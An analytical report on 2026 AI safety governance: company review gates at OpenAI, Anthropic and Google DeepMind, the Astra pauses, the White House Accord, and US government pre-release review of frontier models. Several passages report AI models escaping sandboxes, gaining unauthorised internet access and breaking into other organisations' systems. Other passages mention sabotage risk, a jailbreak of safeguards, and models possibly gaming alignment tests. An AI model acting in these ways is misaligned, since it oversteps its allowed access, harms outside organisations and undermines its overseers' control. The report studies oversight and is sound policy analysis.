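A company can put safety gates at four points in a model's development. The first is before a training run, when reviewers have only the plan and the behaviour of earlier models to judge. The second is during the run, when they can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The third is before staff give the model real work and access to the company's systems, and the fourth is before public release.

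Reviewers at a release gate have the best evidence, but they act too late to prevent harm during training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into at least one other company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, traces the problem to models in training two months earlier, when a release gate could not have stopped it.

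The table compares the companies' main rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Position | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | No general gate | No fixed gate, though an executive approves relevant development decisions |
| During a run | A review at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts point to severe risk | No fixed checkpoint |
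| Before internal use | A review of agents that greatly extend what AI can do | No fixed gate, but a published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks |
| Before release | A review of every frontier model | A published analysis if the model is significantly more capable |

Both companies' practice has moved ahead of these rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the company's review process before internal deployment.

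### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up AI development. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what would count as adequate.

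A planned deployment needs a review if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no existing safeguards report covers the risks. Staff run automated tests and submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or propose different conditions or stronger safeguards.

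The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. The same person appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, because the rules do not allow it to "filibuster". OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, with some redactions. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, although employees can request a summary.

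The framework gives the group powers beyond advice. The group approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might occur and settles doubts about which models the framework covers. It also judges when a model has become Critical, which can trigger a halt under the rules before anyone makes a separate decision. The framework sets no limit on the evidence the group can request, although it should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group could therefore become overbearing, but it could also become timid, because members who annoy the chief executive might not be reappointed.

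OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The 2025 framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must now record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations, but the decision procedure has not changed since 2025.

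OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the 2025 framework, but it does not seem to have published a replacement by early December. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a fuller system, in which a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. Under this system, the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording could mean that the group now sees only some cases, or it could just be imprecise.

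### Anthropic's two decision-makers

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 does not provide for a standing advisory board. Its main review is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Internal experts draft it, colleagues look for weaknesses, and outside experts usually comment.

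The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They pass their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets it in doubtful cases. The Pentagon's under secretary had a similar mix of roles after 1987, both leading the review and making the decision.

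The board and the Trust must each give approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway. This check is well placed because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, show that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and stay more protective than the rival, but it needs no extra approval.

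Anthropic shows outsiders more of its reasoning than OpenAI's framework requires. It publishes the Risk Report, discloses each redaction and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

Outside review of a report's substance is compulsory only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report on a model that can automate AI research is so heavily redacted that outsiders could not judge the risk. Even then, the two executives approve the report before the reviewers receive it, and the reviewers have 30 days to comment.

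Under the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI explains, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this as a general promise in the February 2026 rewrite, reasoning that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

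Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and the company cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In other cases, pausing is now a matter of judgement.

### Google DeepMind's approving body

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also ties reviews to levels of capability. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added an earlier trigger, so assessment now begins when a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level (frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Google DeepMind (2025) says the evidence comes from a broad assessment of risks and capabilities, which ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

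According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body has approved its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. If this summary is right, the body already has the power to decide, so it cannot drift from advice into control in the sense used for the Council. It could still come to direct the work through the conditions it attaches to approvals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page adds that outside parties help "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to choose when.

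### The Astra decisions

The most complete public record of how these gates operate concerns Astra, an OpenAI model. On 7 August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

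Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that label. People outside the company were using it by October.

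The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. The company wrote new security requirements within weeks and let the Astra work that met them continue, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. The wording of the rule permits this, but OpenAI set the standard after finding the danger and also judged which work met the standard.

The August account does not mention the advisory group and attributes every decision to "we". Under the framework, the group should have assessed the test results and recommended safeguards. The account does not show what the group recommended or whether the chief executive agreed.

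Anthropic explained the reasoning behind its decisions that year more clearly, but it was no clearer who had advised on them. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied more on subjective judgment than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

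In August Anthropic judged that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was in effect a conditional approval. The report divides one part of its argument, on models that might pursue the wrong goals, into eight claims of varying strength, and rates catastrophic harm from one undetected form of misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. Readers can test the argument claim by claim, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the internal criticism that the executives received.

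### Who is directing the training runs?

Some interventions in 2026 took place outside the planned gates. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This halt and the August pauses are weak evidence of drift because they followed an incident or a possible threshold breach, which are ordinary grounds for a special review. A steady rise in reviews without such causes would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI's framework does not require it to publish how often the advisory group meets.

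There is better evidence that people concerned with safety were telling researchers how to do their work. After the July incident, OpenAI examined research jobs one by one before letting them resume. It required stronger isolation for code written by models, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which models above a certain capability used tools. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored, so $50 million of such work would need another $10 million. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

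OpenAI researchers could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Amelia Glaese, a company vice president quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is operational control, and it is easy to defend after a model has broken into another company.

This is probably not drift, however, because Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, and managers are entitled to direct their own staff. Drift is harder to judge when an adviser is also a manager. OpenAI's group consists of company leaders, so a member could recommend stronger isolation at a review and then order it through their own department. The Council's members were also both advisers and managers.

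Outsiders cannot check for the third sign of drift, an official who never departs from the advice. Only OpenAI clearly separates a recommendation from a decision, and it does not have to publish the two side by side. At Anthropic, the officer who knows the policy best is also one of the two people who decide. A yearly list of the advisory group's recommendations, marking those the chief executive rejected, would reveal few technical secrets, but at five major releases a year it would take four years to cover 20 decisions.

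The pauses, and OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, suggest that these companies do not approve everything. But they do not show that the advisers were responsible, because executives alarmed by a public break-in might have stopped the work without any advice. Anthropic's decision not to pause is just as ambiguous, since either a careful review or a lenient one could have led to it. The companies have disclosed too little about their advisory bodies to tell whether those bodies direct the work or approve whatever comes before them.

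### The White House Accord and its auditors

More outside evidence may be coming. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

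- Technical controls, including monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also checks the controls.
- An independent board committee that receives reports from both and must see that the company deals with what they find.

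The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

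None of the four layers is a gate, so the chief executive could still approve the next training run after an auditor found that the company's monitoring does not work. The Accord matters more for the evidence it would send to the people who can overrule the chief executive. The board's committee gets its information from the company's leadership under OpenAI's 2025 framework. Under the Accord, such a committee would also hear from the auditor, much as Norway's reviewers report to both the finance ministry and the ministry that wants the project.

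The internal team is more likely to end up running the programme it reviews. It has to find weaknesses and make sure someone fixes them, so it may soon be choosing the fixes. A company could limit this by letting the team reject an inadequate fix but leaving researchers to design a better one.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards. Each company will set its own standards. Business Standard notes that the Accord prescribes no common auditor or testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Until those exist, a company with strict standards and one with lax standards could both pass their audits. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

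OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, give some idea of what an outside assessor might see. OpenAI signed them on 16 November and presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Depending on the task, the assessors can examine checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers. Their first studies cover training and internal use, which the company's older rules covered least. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

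Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could keep the best evidence of drift out of the reports, because an assessor would probably learn in conversation, rather than from a file, whether a researcher had felt free to refuse a reviewer's request.

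## Government review of AI models before release, 2026

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether a model is ready for release. In June 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary review that comes before that decision. Within seven weeks, Anthropic had withdrawn two models because of a government directive, OpenAI had held one back at the government's request, and officials were reportedly choosing who could use new models first. Critics say this amounts to licensing, which the White House denies.

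### Testing before the order

The government had been testing unreleased models for about two years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Department of Commerce, and its predecessor had examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements dating from 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies joined in May 2026, when the centre had already completed more than 40 assessments. The companies decided what to do about the results.

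Officials also influenced who could use a model. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and gave access to about 50 organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, but the White House rejected the plan, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Besides the security risk, officials worried that more users would leave too little computing capacity for the government's own use. The government therefore had an interest in the decision as a customer, and it had not yet written any procedure for reviewing models.

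### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an order on government review of AI models before their release. The White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Tillipman, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, 2026). One objection was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30.

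The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for companies. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, under which a review has four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults other security and technology officials first.
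2. A company may ask for this decision while it is still developing the model.
3. The company may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The company and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order gives officials no power to reject a model or extend the 30-day period, and the company doesn't have to wait for a report. Under the order's wording, a company that gave the government access on 1 September and its partners access on 1 October could release the model to the public on 2 October, even if testers had found a serious weakness. But the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last or say who ends it, so a model could stay there for months without breaking the 30-day limit.

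The test measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Tillipman points out that the NSA director can also designate a model without a request from its developer. The order gives a company no right to challenge the decision in court.

Section 3, which contains all these steps, ends by stating that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Section 5 leaves the other legal powers of government departments unchanged. The order therefore ruled out licensing under the new framework, but did not rule out a department requiring a licence under its other powers. The Department of Commerce used a separate power ten days later.

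### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence from his department. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. He cited export-control laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence.

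The directive covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor weaknesses, all already known, that other public models could also find. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem and the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

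The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but this did not protect Anthropic from a later order to restrict the model. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process for this in law.

On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking the Commerce Department which legal provisions it had relied on and whether it had consulted other agencies and notified the public as required.

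The department relaxed the restrictions in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. An annex listed the partners, roughly 100 of them according to Quartz (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), 19 days after withdrawing the models.

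Anthropic made concessions during the talks. It created additional cybersecurity safeguards and, according to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

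### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Lutnick reportedly wanted to ensure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

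OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. It confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was doing so at the government's request, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording does not establish that officials approved each partner. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI may have described the same arrangement in softer words, or the reporters may have overstated the government's role.

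The testing centre ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their models.

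Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not describe them. He welcomes government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and expects the next review to go more smoothly (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). OpenAI had been less positive when the preview began, saying that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

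### The July reports

On 17 July CNBC reported that officials were starting to decide which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models first, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. Its report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two anonymous sources, one of whom said that companies would in future need explicit government approval for their partners.

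CNBC linked the change to Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity clearinghouse that the administration had launched that week. A source said it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. If the source was right, the clearinghouse was gaining a power that the June order had not mentioned. The order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs.

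The White House again replied that it did not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The denial and the report can both be accurate if the official meant the companies' legal rights and the sources meant what companies felt able to do. But the sources were also partly predicting how a new programme would work, and could have been wrong about that.

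### The framework nobody has published

The order's deadline for the framework was 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public could not see which models it covered, its thresholds or the names of the trusted partners.

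Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. A small developer might not learn that its model was covered until officials contacted it, while a large company that had read the framework could schedule time for the review.

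The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covered and who had access to it. There was no sign of publication by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met AI companies on 3 December and discussed deadlines under the separate White House Accord.

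Officials have good reason to keep part of the review secret, because developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation. Tillipman accepts this but argues that officials could publish the general method and what the designation means, and put the classified threats in a confidential annex. She would also give the public standard to the testing centre and let approved outside assessors carry out some of the tests.

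The testing centre has become less open. According to Tillipman, the Wall Street Journal reported about a week after the order that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The centre was still not publishing research in November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent head and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices.

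Closer contact with the White House might bring the testing centre more money and influence, but it makes the centre's advice harder to check. The US reactor committee publishes its advice, so readers can see when the nuclear regulator rejects it. If the testing centre warned against releasing a model and the White House ignored the warning, the public might never find out.

### The case for calling it licensing

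The fullest version of the critics' argument is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. It argues that the government's steps together work like a licence, although no single step creates one. According to the paper, the government now determines what standards powerful models must meet, who can use them early and when companies may release them to the public. It adds that companies cannot safely refuse, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

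The order and the two cases differ in ways that affect each part of this argument:

| | Order of 2 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The company, although the NSA can designate a model unasked | The Commerce Department, after release | White House offices, before release |
| Legal force | None | A licence requirement with penalties | A request |
| Who chooses early users | The company and the government together | The department, for Mythos 5 from 26 June | Disputed |
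| Who decides on full release | Not stated, so presumably the company | The department | Disputed |

The evidence for the claim about standards is mixed. The NSA's threshold determines which models the government wants to examine, not what a model must meet before release. Lutnick applied a release standard when he judged Anthropic's safeguards appropriate, but he did not publish it. Nobody outside the process knows whether the August framework contains such a standard.

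The government clearly controlled early access to Mythos 5, because Lutnick's annex named the permitted organisations. The evidence for GPT-5.6 is weaker because it comes only from press reports, which OpenAI's statement neither confirms nor contradicts.

The Commerce Department also decided when Anthropic could restore its models to foreign users, and therefore in practice to everyone. The claim that officials chose GPT-5.6's release date depends on the anonymous source who described a green light. Smillie reports that OpenAI itself said it had received one, which makes the White House's denial less convincing.

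Whether companies can refuse is the most important part of the argument and the hardest to test. The Center infers that OpenAI agreed to the limited preview partly because of the directive against Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing fits, but Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so OpenAI might have accepted a limited preview without the directive.

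A company could also agree to a delay without being threatened. Suppose it expects the delay to last 13 days, as OpenAI's did, and thinks that an immediate release might lead to a 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's. If each lost day costs the same, waiting is cheaper only when the chance of a withdrawal is above 68 per cent. But withdrawing a product that customers already rely on probably costs more per day than releasing it late. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to 23 per cent. One well-known withdrawal could easily persuade a cautious company that the risk is that high.

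The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It mainly objects to a president doing so in secret, without explicit authority from Congress or a clear route to the courts. Someone who thought the government was right about Fable 5 could share that objection.

### Three replies

The White House's main reply is that participation is voluntary, and the order does not penalise companies for staying out. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a legal overview on Mondaq, suggests that taking part may still prove close to mandatory, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The best evidence for the White House would be a company that declined a review, released its model and suffered no consequences,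 but no such case is publicly known.

Companies also welcomed the order. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, the head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, praises the order's voluntary and phased approach. But the companies had only the order's text to judge, because its framework did not yet exist. Tillipman thinks they also wanted to help write the framework's terms, avoid a compulsory system and keep good relations with a major customer. By the end of June, both Anthropic and OpenAI had objected to how the government was treating their releases.

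The most persuasive reply is that the Commerce Department forced the one withdrawal under export-control law, which it could have used against Anthropic even if Trump had never signed the order, so the framework itself has not been shown to be compulsory. But a company deciding whether to cooperate will consider all the powers that officials hold, not just those in the framework. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded within days of the directive that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had disclaimed.

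From 12 to 30 June, the Commerce Department formally required a licence for foreign access to both models, so "de facto licensing" understates Anthropic's position in that period. The term plausibly describes the GPT-5.6 release, although OpenAI's private reasons for agreeing are unknown. The claim that the framework companies accepted in August amounts to de facto licensing is unproven. Publishing the framework could settle part of the dispute, particularly if it specifies what happens when testers object to a release.

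### A regulator that is also a customer

Tillipman argues that the federal government can make a review hard for AI companies to refuse, even without export controls or a threat to block a release. The companies sell to the government and want to sell more, and the same government writes the rules and decides who may compete for its contracts.

She describes three ways this could happen. Congress could require agencies to buy only models that have been through the review. The president could get a similar result through purchasing rules. Or an agency could quietly favour companies that take part, for example by giving their bids a better technical score. The last method leaves the least evidence, because a company that loses a contract by two points out of 100 may not know that the review made the difference.

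A preference for voluntary review can later become a requirement. Tillipman's example is FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services. It began as White House guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and later gained a basis in law. However, FedRAMP had a public standard that companies could prepare for. There is no evidence yet that agencies have turned the AI framework into a requirement.

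Companies already had reason to worry about losing government business. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and the government had told agencies to stop using the company's technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that officials could use the selection of trusted partners against companies they were in conflict with.

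This pressure resembles the influence that OSD's staff had in the 1970s through their say over budgets. It differs from drift because the government was already a customer when the testing centre began work, and did not gain its purchasing power gradually by reviewing models. Limiting the centre to advice would not remove that power.

### Where the events fit the definition of drift

Of the bodies involved, the testing centre is the closest to an advisory board that could come to run what it reviews. Nothing published suggests that it took control of a release or told a company how to build a model. White House offices and the Commerce Secretary issued the requests and the directive, using their own powers or influence.

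These officials mainly gained control of the gate decision. Lutnick decided whether foreign nationals could use Fable 5, much as a Secretary of Defense decided whether a weapon could enter production. The change was also sudden, with a directive requiring a licence coming only ten days after an order promising a voluntary review. A sudden transfer of the decision to the government may be more serious than gradual drift, but changing an advisory board's rules would not prevent it.

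The clearinghouse comes closer to the pattern of reviewers coming to run programmes, if it did expand from coordinating software repairs to approving users while its founding text stayed the same. So does the work that companies did to satisfy officials. OpenAI made many changes to get GPT-5.6 released, and Anthropic added safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted its controls.

Those changes would amount to operational control if officials dictated a method, such as a particular filter, rather than asking for a result, such as stopping one kind of attack. The companies may also have volunteered the changes after seeing test results, which is how advice is supposed to work. Neither the officials nor the companies have published enough detail to tell which happened.

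Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitment to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" when he approved limited access to Mythos 5. The wording is broad enough to cover much more than the original jailbreak, so officials could cite it in later discussions about the same models, just as conditions from one Council review could restrict a weapon's manager at the next. There is no public evidence that they have done so.

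### Choosing users and judging risk

Deciding who receives a model differs from advising on its dangers. A tester might report that a model can break into a common type of hospital software and that its safeguards fail once in every 200 attempts. Another tester could repeat the work and dispute the results, and the company could fix the safeguards. A list of recipients that includes one hospital group and leaves out another is harder to check, unless officials explain how they chose.

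Organisations on the list also gain a commercial advantage. They can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model, and they can start building products before their competitors. An official who chooses them needs to be fair between rivals as well as right about cybersecurity. The Center for American Progress gives an extreme hypothetical case in which an administration grants early access to its own party's national committee before an election and refuses it to the other party's. Outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism under an unpublished framework.

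Restricting users can still be a sensible way to reduce risk. If a model finds thousands of software flaws, the people who maintain that software should have the model before criminals do. The June order gave the government a share in selecting trusted partners for this reason, so joint selection was part of the original plan rather than drift. Selection by officials alone, which CNBC's sources described, would go beyond the order's wording.

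Officials could control the risk without choosing each user. They could require partners to maintain important software, keep the model on secure systems and check the identity of staff who use it, and then let the company admit any organisation that qualified. That would work like a threshold in a defence programme. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) similarly said in June that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access.

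## Does the defence record apply to gates for AI training and deployment?

One could predict from the Council's history that people who now advise on AI training runs and releases will end up directing the research. This prediction rests on three premises.

1. Reviewers depend on developers for their evidence.
2. People blame reviewers more for harm than for delay.
3. Nobody has settled the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so special reviews will multiply.

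If these are true, and the developer also can't proceed until the reviewers are satisfied, reviewers will keep asking for tests and attaching conditions until they are directing the work instead of advising on it. OSD's staff could hold up a weapon's next milestone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for the most part, outside evaluators of AI can look and warn but not stop anything.

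### Evidence that only the developer has

AI reviewers depend heavily on developers. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from models under test but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outsider could hardly have found these incidents without those records.

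Even with full access, reviewers would have weak evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. Defence reviewers also relied on the services for data, but they could agree on what counted as a missile hitting its target.

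But this dependence doesn't clearly lead the board to direct the programme. In Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever knows more has real authority, and here that is usually the developer. A poorly informed board that cannot make the developer wait is more likely to approve whatever it sees.

### Blame for harm and blame for delay

Polling supports the premise about blame, at least for a public agency, where an official who approved a dangerous model could expect far more anger than one who held back a safe model for a month. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that about 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

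Delay inside a company clearly harms people, including customers, investors and the researchers whose work has stopped. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Federal officials may feel similar pressure, since in September President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown. The premise therefore fits an independent regulator better than a company panel whose members the chief executive appoints.

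### Unsettled thresholds

The simplest threshold is the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵, and the earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts such figures only as a first screen. Developers can arrange a run to stay below the limit, and later training can add dangerous abilities with little computation.

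Tests of what a model can do are more relevant but produce false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a model at 12 checkpoints for three kinds of danger, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 84 per cent. If the chance for each test is 1 per cent, the chance for the whole run is still 30 per cent.

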